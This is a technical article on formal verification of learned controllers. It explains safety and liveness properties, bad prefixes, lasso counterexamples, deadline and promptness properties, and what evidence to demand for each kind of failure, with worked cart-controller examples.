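# Counterexamples for learned controllers: what to demand for safety and for liveness

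## What a learned controller is and the two ways it can fail

A controller is the part of a machine that determines, moment by moment, what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or which thruster a spacecraft fires. For most of the history of engineering, people wrote the controller's rule for choosing actions by hand. In a learned controller, a training algorithm produces the rule, usually as a neural network, through a kind of systematic trial and error called reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning became known for its use in computer games, but according to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), its original purpose was to build controllers for robots and other autonomous systems that act in the physical world, where a failure can do physical harm.

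Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every possible run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes one central technique, model checking, as exploring every execution of a model. Model checking either confirms that every execution meets the requirement or produces a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it. The form of the counterexample depends on the requirement. A finite record of a run is enough if it shows something forbidden happening, but it can't show that a requirement for something to happen eventually was violated, because the event might still happen after the record ends.

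### The policy and its closed loop

The *policy* is the learned function that takes what the controller observes and returns an action. The *environment* is whatever the action works on: the vehicle's own body, the road, the weather, other drivers. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, in enough detail that the state and the action together determine what comes next, or at least the probability of each outcome.

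A cart on a straight track is one of the simplest examples. Its state is one number x, the distance to a wall. The policy receives x and returns a displacement, which the environment adds to x. If the cart is at 1.75 and the displacement is −0.6, the new position is 1.15. The policy then receives 1.15, and the process repeats. The policy and environment, each acting on the other, form the *closed loop*, and the sequence of states in one run is a *trace*. A trace is finite if someone stops the run or stops watching, and infinite otherwise.

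Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, study a neural network that steers a spacecraft, and their description of the loop fits in one equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

The policy π turns the current state into an action, and the transition function f turns the state and the action into the next state. For the cart, f is addition. When f contains no randomness, the starting state fixes the entire trace. But a requirement normally covers a range of starting states, so the verifier must check the traces from all of them, and a single bad trace violates the requirement.

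One way to verify a policy is to check it alone, one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. Such checks need no model of the environment, and their tools are the most mature for learned policies, but they leave most questions about a controller unanswered. A policy's actions determine which states it must deal with later, so small errors can add up. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety after many. In the cart example, a displacement of −0.6 does no harm at 1.75, but whether it was a good choice depends on the two or three displacements that follow. Checks over whole traces still lack standard benchmarks.

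### Training on reward

The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step. For the cart, it might be +10 for docking, −10 for touching the wall and −0.1 for every step in between.

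Training runs in episodes. Each episode begins in some starting state, and the policy acts until the task ends or the episode reaches a step limit. The episode's total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where later rewards count for less. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the average total, roughly by making actions that led to high totals more likely. After many episodes, the designer stops training and freezes the weights. Post-training verification starts from the resulting fixed function.

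This procedure does not guarantee that the policy meets a requirement in every run. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, the safety reward is zero while the state is inside the safe region and negative once any coordinate leaves it. This penalty makes visits to unsafe states less likely but does not rule them out. The algorithm improves the average reward, which can be very high even if the policy crashes from a small fraction of the starting states. Episodes are even weaker evidence that a policy never reaches its goal, because each episode ends. A cart that has not docked by the step limit might have docked soon after.

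### Something bad, or never anything good

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) named the two kinds of requirement *safety* and *liveness*, terms that are still used. The paper is about programs in which several processes run at once, with too many possible orders of execution to test them all. Informally, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually stops when given a correct input. The paper treats the two in separate sections because the techniques for proving them are quite different.

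The distinction between safety and liveness applies directly to controllers. For Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft, always staying below a velocity limit is a safety property, and eventually reaching the destination is a liveness property. They call the combination a reach-while-avoid task, in which every trace from the initial states must eventually reach a goal state and must contain no unsafe states.

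The cart has a task of this kind. It starts with 1 < x ≤ 2, must never reach the wall (x ≤ 0), and must eventually reach the dock (0 < x ≤ 0.5). The three controllers below are made by hand so that anyone can check them with a pencil, although controller A does have the form of a very small neural network. ReLU, a standard building block of such networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

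| Controller | Displacement at position x | A run | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5·ReLU(x − 1) | 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … | never docks: a liveness failure |
| B | −0.6 while x is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1.75, 1.15, 0.55, −0.05 | hits the wall: a safety failure |
| C | −0.3 while x is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 2, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 | no failure: docks from every start |

Controller A halves the distance to the point 1 at each step, so the cart approaches 1 but never gets past it. It never touches the wall either. Under controller B, the cart stays at −0.05 after the collision, so this run also misses the dock. However, the first three steps are enough to show that controller B fails, because they include the collision.

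### The exact definitions

Lamport's wording leaves room to argue about what counts as "something". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) removes this ambiguity with a definition of liveness, and also defines safety formally. Let S be the set of states, S* the set of finite sequences of states and S^ω the set of infinite ones. Every complete run counts as infinite, because one that terminates repeats its last state for ever. A property P is the set of infinite sequences it permits, and a system has P if all its traces are in P.

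P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that already condemns it. In symbols, for every σ in S^ω:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β in S^ω

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is those states followed by β. Such a beginning is a *bad prefix*, which Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* as a finite sequence that cannot be extended to an infinite sequence in P. They call it minimal if none of its shorter beginnings is bad. Controller B's run 1.75, 1.15, 0.55, −0.05 is a minimal bad prefix for "never reach the wall", since without the last state the cart is at 0.55 and could still stop before the wall.

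The bad thing can be a sequence of states rather than a single bad state. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a property over the symbols 0 and 1 that permits only two sequences, all 0s and all 1s. Neither symbol is bad in itself, but a prefix becomes bad at the first change from one to the other.

P is a liveness property if no finite trace is beyond rescue:

for every α in S* there is a β in S^ω such that αβ ∈ P

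The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the system cannot produce. For example, the positions 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 could be followed by 0.8 and 0.4, and a cart at 0.4 has docked. Controller A will never do that, but the four positions alone do not rule it out. Ruling it out requires examining the controller or having the whole infinite trace. This is why a log file can be a complete counterexample to a safety property but, however long it is, cannot by itself be a counterexample to a liveness property.

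The cart's full requirement consists of a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way.

Papers on learned controllers often use narrower definitions of safety and liveness than Alpern and Schneider do. Mandal and colleagues and *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) both define a safety violation as a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state, and a liveness violation as an infinite trajectory with no good state. These definitions are enough for the cart, but they don't cover some properties that Alpern and Schneider include. Alpern and Schneider count "first come, first served" as a safety property, which is violated when a request is served out of turn, and one can recognise that only by knowing the order of arrival. They count freedom from starvation as a liveness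 property, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so reaching one good state is not enough.

Papers also sometimes use these terms loosely. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists under liveness the requirement that a robot's speed always stay above a certain value, which sounds like a demand for progress. By the formal definition it is a safety property, because a run up to any moment when the speed is too low is a bad prefix.

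Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Dock eventually" is a liveness property. "Dock within 20 steps" is a *deadline property*, and therefore a safety property, because 20 steps without docking are enough to prove a violation. Each system in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a goal set, a set of unsafe states for each step and a finite time horizon T. Requiring the system to reach the goal within T steps is a deadline property, not a liveness property in the strict sense. Whether anything is lost by using a deadline instead depends on whether someone can choose a sensible T.

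### Four temporal operators

Verifiers commonly write requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them recur throughout the subject:

- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
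- p W q ("weak until"): as with U, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever.

The cart's requirement becomes G(x > 0) ∧ F(0 < x ≤ 0.5). Operators can also be nested. Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that must visit each of two offices infinitely often, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. "Infinitely often" is written G F, which means that at every step a visit is happening now or will happen later.

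U adds a liveness requirement to W. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* uses the formula G(request → (request U grant)), which requires every request to stay in force until it is granted, and requires the grant to come eventually. With W in place of U, the request must still stay in force until the grant, but the grant may never come. The weakened formula is a safety property, because a trace can violate it only at a definite step, where the request lapses without a grant.

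### Lassos, and why finite systems have them

A liveness violation is an infinite trace, so no tool can print one out state by state. For systems with finitely many states, a tool can instead report a *lasso*, an infinite trace that consists of a finite stem followed by a finite loop that repeats forever. The tool only has to list the stem and the loop.

*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) gives the example of a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. The model also contains a state −1, which has a transition to 0 but no transition leading into it. The requirement F(state = −1), that the counter eventually reaches −1, therefore fails. The counterexample is the loop 0, 1, 2, 3, with no stem.

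If a finite system has any violation, it has one of this shape. If a system with n states violates the requirement F p, then p never holds on some infinite trace. At least one state must occur twice among the first n + 1 states of that trace. The states before its first occurrence form the stem, and those from the first occurrence up to but not including the second form the loop. The system can repeat this loop forever because the transition it first took out of the repeated state is available every time it returns there. Every state on the lasso comes from the original trace, so p never holds on it. The stem and loop together contain at most n states, so the lasso has a finite description and is short compared with the system.

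For other requirements, this recipe can remove the violation. Suppose a robot must stay out of room 3, and it goes from room 1 to room 2, back to room 1, and then into room 3. The first state to recur is room 1, but the loop between rooms 1 and 2 never enters room 3, so the resulting lasso satisfies the requirement. A general argument has to account for how far the violation has progressed, and uses an automaton to track this.

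A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence one symbol at a time, changing state as it reads. It accepts the sequence if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it. In one of Vardi's examples, the automaton has two states, which record whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. Only the 0-state is accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the sequences that contain infinitely many 0s.

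*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) bases model checking on the fact that every temporal-logic formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. To check a system against a formula φ, the verifier builds the automaton for "not φ" and has it read the trace as the system runs. Each combined state pairs a system state with an automaton state. In the rooms example, room 1 before the robot has entered room 3 and room 1 afterwards belong to different pairs, so the verifier cannot close the loop too early. Any infinite run of pairs that visits accepting states of the automaton infinitely often corresponds to a trace that violates φ.

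The recurrence argument applies again, in the form Vardi gives. The system and the automaton are both finite, so there are finitely many pairs. A run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must therefore visit some accepting pair t infinitely often. The part of the run up to the first t is the stem, and the part from there to the next t is the loop. Repeating the loop forever visits t infinitely often, so the automaton accepts and the trace violates φ. Removing the automaton's state from each pair leaves a lasso in the system.

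Safety violations have lassos too, but the loop is unnecessary because every continuation of a bad prefix is a violation. Kupferman and Vardi therefore replace the search for bad cycles with a search for finite bad prefixes, which only requires checking which states the system can reach. They add that a finite error trace is often more helpful to the user than an infinite one. Liveness violations do need the loop, but the argument that guarantees one requires a finite set of states. A cart's position is a real number, and controller A's run from 2 passes through 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/4, 1 + 1/8 and so on without ever visiting the same position twice.

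## Splitting a requirement into a safety part and a liveness part

The cart's requirement is easy to split because "and" joins the safety part, "never touch the wall", to the liveness part, "eventually dock". Many requirements combine the two parts in a single clause. For example, a trace violates "keep the request in force until the grant comes" if the request is dropped too early or if the grant never comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, however it is worded, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their proof shows how to find both.

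### The closure and the remainder

Let P be any property. Its *closure* contains every infinite trace that never gets beyond rescue, meaning that each of its finite beginnings still has some continuation in P:

cl(P) = {σ ∈ S^ω : for every i ≥ 0 there is a β in S^ω such that σᵢβ ∈ P}

The closure is the safety part. The liveness part is P together with everything outside the closure:

live(P) = P ∪ (S^ω \ cl(P))

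The intersection of cl(P) and live(P) is P. Every trace in P is also in cl(P), since the trace itself continues each of its own beginnings. The traces in live(P) that are not in P all lie outside cl(P), so the intersection excludes them.

The closure is a safety property because every trace outside it has some beginning with no continuation in P. Every trace with that beginning is also outside the closure, so that beginning is a bad prefix.

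Every finite trace α has a continuation in live(P), so live(P) is a liveness property. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in live(P). If it has none, all its continuations lie outside the closure of P, and live(P) contains all of them.

Alpern and Schneider characterise the closure as the smallest safety property that contains P. It therefore implies every safety demand that follows from P, even those nobody wrote down.

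### The same split on an automaton

For a requirement in the form of an automaton, the split takes a few edits. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, give the procedure for deterministic Büchi automata, which have at most one possible move for each input. An input with no move makes the automaton reject. The formula a U b needs two states:

| State | Input: a without b | Input: b | Input: neither |
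|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | stay in waiting | go to done | no move |
| done (accepting) | stay in done | stay in done | stay in done |

We get the safety part by deleting every state from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state and making all remaining states accepting. Here we delete nothing, because "waiting" can still lead to "done". Once "waiting" is accepting, the automaton also accepts traces that keep it in "waiting" for ever, with a always true, so it now recognises a W b.

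We build the liveness part from the original automaton by making the same deletions, adding a new accepting state that loops to itself on every input, and sending every missing move there. A trace in which a stops holding before b holds now reaches the new state and passes. A trace still fails only if, at every step, a holds and b does not.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, split the formula slightly differently:

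a U b = (a W b) ∧ F b

Their liveness part, F b, is stricter than the one from the automaton because it also rejects traces in which a stops holding and b never holds. Intersecting either one with a W b gives the same result. Their worked example is a six-bit counter that starts at 0, with a true below 60 and b true at exactly 60. The counter satisfies both parts, even though neither a nor b holds at 61, because a only has to hold until b does.

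A violating trace can break both the safety part and the liveness part if the liveness part is F b, but it breaks exactly one of them if the liveness part is live(P). The choice therefore affects how a verifier counts failures.

### The cart's requirement

For the cart, P is G(x > 0) ∧ F(0 < x ≤ 0.5). Any finite trace of positive positions can be extended to a trace in P, for example by repeating 0.4 forever, but a trace that has touched the wall cannot. The closure is therefore G(x > 0). The construction gives "eventually dock or touch the wall" as the liveness part, though a person would more naturally write "eventually dock".

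Controller A breaks the liveness part in both versions. Controller B's run from 1.75 runs into the wall and stays there, so it breaks only the safety part under the construction, but both parts under the natural wording. The construction's version is better for diagnosis because B's collision does not also count as a lack of progress.

Splitting clause by clause worked here, but it can miss a safety requirement that follows only from the clauses together. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) distils 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature into 22 patterns, with a formula for each. Two of the patterns are "visit a place" and "after a given event, avoid a place". Suppose a robot must eventually visit the clean room, F clean, and must never enter it after being in the paint shop, G(paint → G ¬clean). A robot that goes to the paint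 shop first has broken neither clause, but it can no longer satisfy both, so that short trace is a bad prefix for the mission. The closure of the whole mission also requires ¬paint W clean, which forbids the paint shop until the robot has visited the clean room. A verifier who checked only the written safety clause would miss this requirement and look for an infinite trace.

An unlucky wording can even hide the safety part completely. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, with at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For example, "never touch the wall, or end up at 0.4 for ever" and "never touch the wall, or end up at 0.3 for ever" are both liveness properties, because any finite trace can still end up at the named position. No trace can end up at both positions for ever, so their intersection is "never touch the wall", which is a pure safety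 property.

### Common controller requirements

Standard training tasks cover several kinds of requirement. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three of them as formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, driving a car up to a goal is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is `F G up`. The table adds common robot missions and applies the closure to each.

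| Requirement | Formula | Safety part | Liveness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | G ¬crash | all of it | none |
| Reach a goal | F goal | none | all of it |
| Reach a goal while avoiding collisions | G ¬crash ∧ F goal | G ¬crash | F goal |
| Answer every request | G(request → F answer) | none | all of it |
| Settle near a set point | F G near | none | all of it |
| Keep visiting A and B, in any order | G F A ∧ G F B | none | all of it |
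| Visit A and then B, and never B before A | (¬B U A) ∧ F(A ∧ F B) | ¬B W A | F(A ∧ F B) |

Settling is a pure liveness requirement, even though it sounds like a stability requirement, because a pendulum that has fallen a thousand times can still swing up and stay up.

The last row corrects a mistake that Menghi and colleagues describe. An engineer who wants a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office might write F(kitchen ∧ F office). That formula lets the robot visit the office first, as long as it returns there after the kitchen. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules this out. The first formula has no safety part, so no finite trace could have shown that a robot was wrong to visit the office first.

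Software can now do some of this writing. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use patterns of this kind to turn plain instructions into formulas on a robot's own computer. Their translator always produces a well-formed formula, but it can still differ from what the user meant. Someone should therefore check the formula before splitting it, because even a correct split of the wrong formula makes the verifier look for the wrong evidence.

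### Why requirements end up under the wrong heading

The everyday wording of a requirement doesn't reliably show whether it is a safety or a liveness requirement. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a robot's minimum speed under liveness and gives two similar examples, a tank that must fill faster than it empties and a laser scanner that must always rotate. Each has the form G p, which makes it a safety requirement. The liveness label is understandable because motion looks like progress, but a robot can circle at full speed forever, so proving that it keeps up its speed doesn't prove that it ever reaches its goal.

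It is just as easy to mistake a liveness property for a safety property. Menghi and colleagues' avoidance patterns include one that requires a robot to enter a location *at least* three times. This is a liveness property because the robot can always make another visit later. "At most three times" is a safety property, which a fourth visit violates. "Exactly three times" combines the safety and liveness properties.

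The word "good" in "something good eventually happens" can mislead, because a liveness property need not describe a desirable outcome. In *Liveness Manifestos*, a collection of short statements by researchers connected with a workshop on liveness, Müller-Olm remarks that "F dead" ("eventually dead") is a liveness property.

Looking for bad prefixes is more reliable than going by the requirement's wording. If only some violations have a bad prefix, the requirement has a safety part and a liveness part, which need separate treatment.

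### Deadlines

The deadline property F≤k p means "p holds now or within the next k steps", so "dock within 10 steps" is F≤10(0 < x ≤ 0.5). Under controller A, a cart that starts at 2 is at 1 + 1/1024 after ten steps, so a log of those steps is a complete counterexample. With the deadline, the cart's whole requirement is a safety property.

Some researchers conclude that liveness has no practical use. Hungar argues in *Liveness Manifestos* that a liveness property is useless in practice without a bound, and that adding a bound makes it a safety property. Abdulla adds that an engineer is not satisfied to learn that a program will terminate within a year. Emerson's example is a real-time system that must grant each request within nine steps.

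The step about bounds is correct by definition, but the claim that an unbounded property is useless holds only for what people want from a system, not for what they can learn by checking it. In *Liveness*, a set of course notes, Lamport accepts that "terminates within a billion years" is a safety property, but replies that an algorithm that never terminates won't terminate in a billion years either. A liveness violation therefore refutes every deadline. Controller A's ten-step log refutes only deadlines of ten steps or fewer, and someone could always ask for twenty. But its position after n steps is 1 + 1/2ⁿ, which never falls to 0.5, so it can't meet any deadline.

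Lamport also regards liveness as a useful compromise between checking safety alone and working out exact times, which complicates the model. In *Liveness Manifestos*, he advises proving eventual progress and catching slowness by testing. That advice was for concurrent programs, where average speed usually matters most. The advice fits less well where one late response can cause an accident, as with a braking controller.

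If the deadline k is too small, it causes false alarms. Controller C docks from every start, but it needs five steps from 2, so a four-step deadline would reject it even though it works. If k is too large, the check needs a lot of computation. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi note in *From Liveness to Promptness* that F≤k is shorthand for k nested "next step" operators, and that a large bound can produce a very large automaton. For a neural policy, a solver can prove that it meets a deadline by examining all k-step runs at once, but this query contains k copies of the network.

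Kupferman and colleagues also observe that designers often don't know the bound in advance, because it depends on the system and can change with it. This should be especially true of learned controllers, since each retraining produces a new policy with new timing. The best deadlines therefore come from the task. If the cart's battery lasts 200 steps, the deadline should be 200 steps whatever the policy does. Without such an outside limit, the deadline is a guess about the policy's timing, and missing it may show only that the guess was wrong.

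Deadlines also help in training. Yang and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies the formula. This condition holds for "dock within 10 steps" but not for "dock eventually" or for "never touch the wall", which no finite trace can confirm.

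The illustration has two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a trap. Each attempt at either action works with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. After N attempts, the chance that the learner has seen any action work is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to zero if p is small enough. The learner then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it never reaches the goal. Under a short deadline, a wrong guess makes little difference because even the right action would rarely have succeeded in time. The theorem limits what training can guarantee in an unknown environment, but a verifier can still prove liveness for a frozen policy in a known model.

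### Asking for a bound without naming it

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi offer a way to demand a deadline without choosing one. Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, adds an operator Fₚ, "promptly eventually". A system satisfies Fₚ p if there is some number k such that p arrives within k steps on every trace. The change from F lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- F dock: for every trace there is a k such that the trace docks within k steps.
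- Fₚ dock: there is a k such that every trace docks within k steps.

In a system with n states, requiring every run to reach a goal eventually is equivalent to requiring every run to reach it within n steps, because a run that goes more than n steps without reaching the goal contains a lasso that never reaches it.

Even a system with three states can always settle eventually without there being a bound on how long it takes. In Kupferman and colleagues' example, q holds in the initial state, where the system may stay for any length of time. If it leaves, it passes through one state without q and then stays for ever in a state with q. Every trace satisfies F G q, but a trace that leaves after k steps settles only after that, so no bound covers all traces. Similarly, a balanced pendulum that someone may knock over once, at any time, always settles in the end, but there is no bound on when.

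With real-valued positions, even reaching a goal can lack a common bound. Consider a fourth hand-made controller for the cart, D, which backs away before it docks:

- While 1 < x ≤ 1.5, the displacement is x − 1, which doubles the cart's distance from the point 1.
- While x > 1.5, the displacement is −1.5, which takes the cart straight into the dock.
- Otherwise, the displacement is 0.

Controller D docks from every permitted start and never touches the wall. From 1.5 it docks in two steps, going to 2 and then to 0.5. More generally, from 1 + 1/2ᵐ it takes m + 1 steps, and m can be arbitrarily large. Controller D therefore satisfies "dock eventually", but for any deadline there is a permitted start from which it docks too late.

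The environment can also remove the bound. Suppose some of controller C's commands get lost, and the cart stands still when that happens. Under the fairness assumption that commands get through infinitely often, the cart always docks, but the losses can delay it by any amount. In *Liveness Manifestos*, Sistla defends liveness on the grounds that designers who know only that a channel or scheduler is fair can in general prove only liveness.

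A stronger assumption restores the bound. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) studies promptness for concurrent processes under bounded fairness, which requires each process to move at least once in every b + 1 steps. If the cart's channel never loses more than b commands in a row, controller C docks within 5(b + 1) steps.

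For finite systems, checking promptness takes about as long as ordinary model checking, with time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. The method of Kupferman and colleagues avoids searching for the bound k, which can be exponential in the length of the formula. It colours the steps of a trace in alternating green and red blocks. If no block is longer than k and every awaited event arrives within two blocks, then no wait exceeds 2k.

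To refute promptness, the algorithm looks for a trace in which a wait lasts longer than two blocks and every block contains a repeated state. Repeating the loops between occurrences of these states enough times makes the blocks, and therefore the wait, longer than any k.

The refutation has to take this form because a single trace can violate Fₚ dock only by never docking. A trace that docks after a million steps is consistent with a bound of a million. If every trace docks, a violation requires a family of traces that includes, for every k, one that takes more than k steps to dock. A finite system can generate such a family by repeating loops. Controller D's runs never visit a position twice before docking, so its family consists instead of runs from the starts 1 + 1/2ᵐ, which someone has to find by reasoning about the controller.

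## Deciding what evidence to demand for each kind of failure

Splitting a requirement settles what kind of trace can violate it. The auditor must then decide what a violation report has to contain so that someone who did not run the test can check it. In software verification, such a record is called a *witness*. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for exchanging programs, requirements and witnesses between tools. Its rules were written for programs, but most of them also apply to controllers.

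### A safety violation that anyone can replay

A safety witness in this format describes one path to the violation and specifies every choice that the program leaves open. One example given for the format is a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly moving 1 from y to x. Its loop runs once too often, so 1 + 1 comes out as 3. The witness lists only the starting values and the condition that fails, because the program determines every later step. A second tool can confirm the bug by running the program from those values.

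In a closed loop, only the initial state and the *disturbances* are left to choose. Disturbances are whatever the policy does not control, such as gusts, sensor errors and lost commands. An auditor should ask for both, along with the resulting states and the policy's observations and actions. Recording the actions allows two separate checks, even though a deterministic policy computes them from its observations. Feeding the recorded observations to the policy shows whether this version, rather than an earlier one, produced the recorded actions. Feeding the recorded actions and disturbances to the environment model shows whether the model reproduces the recorded states.

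The initial state must be exact because failing starts can be very rare. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six decision-tree policies for CartPole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. All six had a near-maximal average return, yet the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 10⁸ sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 random episodes would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failing start.

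The same experiment shows why the auditor should insist on a replay. The verifier follows boxes of states instead of single states, and each box can be slightly larger than the exact set it encloses. The excess is tiny at each step but accumulates, so a box can touch the forbidden region even when no real run does. König and colleagues report concrete failing episodes for two of the six policies. For the other four, the lack of a proof is not a counterexample, and any violation the verifier reports could be spurious.

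### The point of no return

A controller often makes its mistake before the step at which it breaks a rule. Suppose the cart has momentum, so its state is its distance x from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. At each step, the policy either keeps the speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1, and the cart then moves a distance equal to its current speed. If it brakes at every step from speed 5, it travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units before stopping. From speed v, it travels v(v − 1)/2 units, so it cannot avoid a collision if x ≤ v(v − 1)/2.

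Suppose a log records the cart coasting at speed 5 through positions 23, 18, 13 and 8, then braking as hard as it can through 4 and 1 to −1. The mistake was coasting at 13, because braking there would have stopped the cart at 3, and by 8 it was too late to avoid a collision. An engineer who looks only at the last few steps may instead search for a fault in the brakes, since the collision happens under full braking.

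*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The irrecoverable states and the violations together form the *losing set*, and the point of no return is the step at which the trace enters that set. The definition has to cover every action, including those the policy would never choose. With a deterministic policy and no disturbances, the cart's collision was already certain at 23, so "certain under this policy" would not single out any step.

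Disturbances turn the definition into a game between the controller and the environment. A state is losing if the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the winning set, and *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) proposes a way to learn winning sets from counterexamples, even for games with uncountably many states. For a finite system, a short procedure computes the losing set:

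1. Start with the states that violate the requirement.
2. Add every state in which each available action has some disturbance that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

With real-valued states, the repetition may never end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* therefore assumes that a violation always follows within some fixed number of steps, H*, after the system enters an irrecoverable state. The auditor then knows how far back from the violation to look. For the braking cart at speeds up to 5, H* is 4.

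Some substitutes for the full losing set take less computation. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for one trace that completes the task, and backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state. A state on the successful trace is a *boundary state* if the search also tried a dead end from it, so one wrong action there can lead to an unsafe state. König and colleagues simply go back ten steps from each CartPole violation and retrain the policy from there, because training that starts with the pole already down cannot teach the policy to recover.

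### Informative and shortest bad prefixes

A bad prefix proves a violation, but a reader may not see why. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), where X means "at the next step". The second half requires q to be both true and false at the next step, which is impossible, so a single state without p is a bad prefix. But the reader has to notice the contradiction to see that. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix *informative* if it shows the whole violation without such reasoning.

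They sort safety properties into three levels on this basis. A property is *intentionally safe* if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with G p. It is *accidentally safe* if some bad prefixes are uninformative but every violating trace still has an informative one. It is *pathologically safe* if some violating trace has no informative bad prefix. They expect accidentally and pathologically safe formulas to be rare in practice because such formulas contain redundant parts.

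Robot missions can produce uninformative prefixes even when the specification has no redundancy. Suppose a robot must visit the clean room but must never enter it after the paint shop. If it enters the paint shop first, it has already failed, although its log doesn't yet show a broken clause. An auditor should therefore ask for the reason for the failure along with the trace whenever the last state does not make it obvious.

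The reported trace may also be longer than necessary. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a temporal-logic formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, so Kupferman and Vardi recommend a smaller one that recognises at least one bad prefix of each violating trace. The smaller automaton would report the violation late for the formula with the contradiction.

Even a minimal bad prefix is not always the shortest available. Controller B's run 1.75, 1.15, 0.55, −0.05 is minimal, but a run that starts at 1.15 hits the wall one step sooner. *Shortest Counterexamples for Symbolic Model Checking of LTL with Past* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) notes that shorter counterexamples are usually easier to understand. The longer run is still worth keeping because a repair has to cover both starting points.

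### A loop that never reaches the goal

A finite trace cannot refute a liveness property by itself, but it can when combined with knowledge of the system. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Kupferman and Gal Vardi (not the Moshe Vardi of the earlier paper) consider a system that enters an error state and stops answering requests. The trace is not a bad prefix in the usual sense, because some continuation would contain the missing answers. But this system cannot produce any such continuation, so the trace is bad *relative to the system*.

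The simplest proof of a liveness failure in a deterministic closed-loop system is a lasso, a stem followed by a loop. Once the whole state recurs, the system must repeat the same steps. The auditor should ask for a stem that begins in a permitted initial state, and a loop that contains no goal state and returns exactly to the state where it began.

"The whole state" means everything that influences what happens next. A robot that shuttles between two rooms may not be in a loop, because it may head for the charger once its battery runs low, so the battery's charge is part of the state. Some policies, such as recurrent neural networks, carry memory from one step to the next and can act differently when they return to the same place. That memory is also part of the state, as are timers and sensor filters.

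Rounding can make a state appear to recur when it hasn't. Controller D doubles the cart's distance from the point 1 until it docks, so the cart moves from 1 + 1/1024 to 1 + 1/512 and then to 1 + 1/256. A log with two decimals shows 1.00 three times in a row, as if the cart had stopped for good, but the cart docks on its eleventh step. A check for recurrence must therefore compare the exact stored values.

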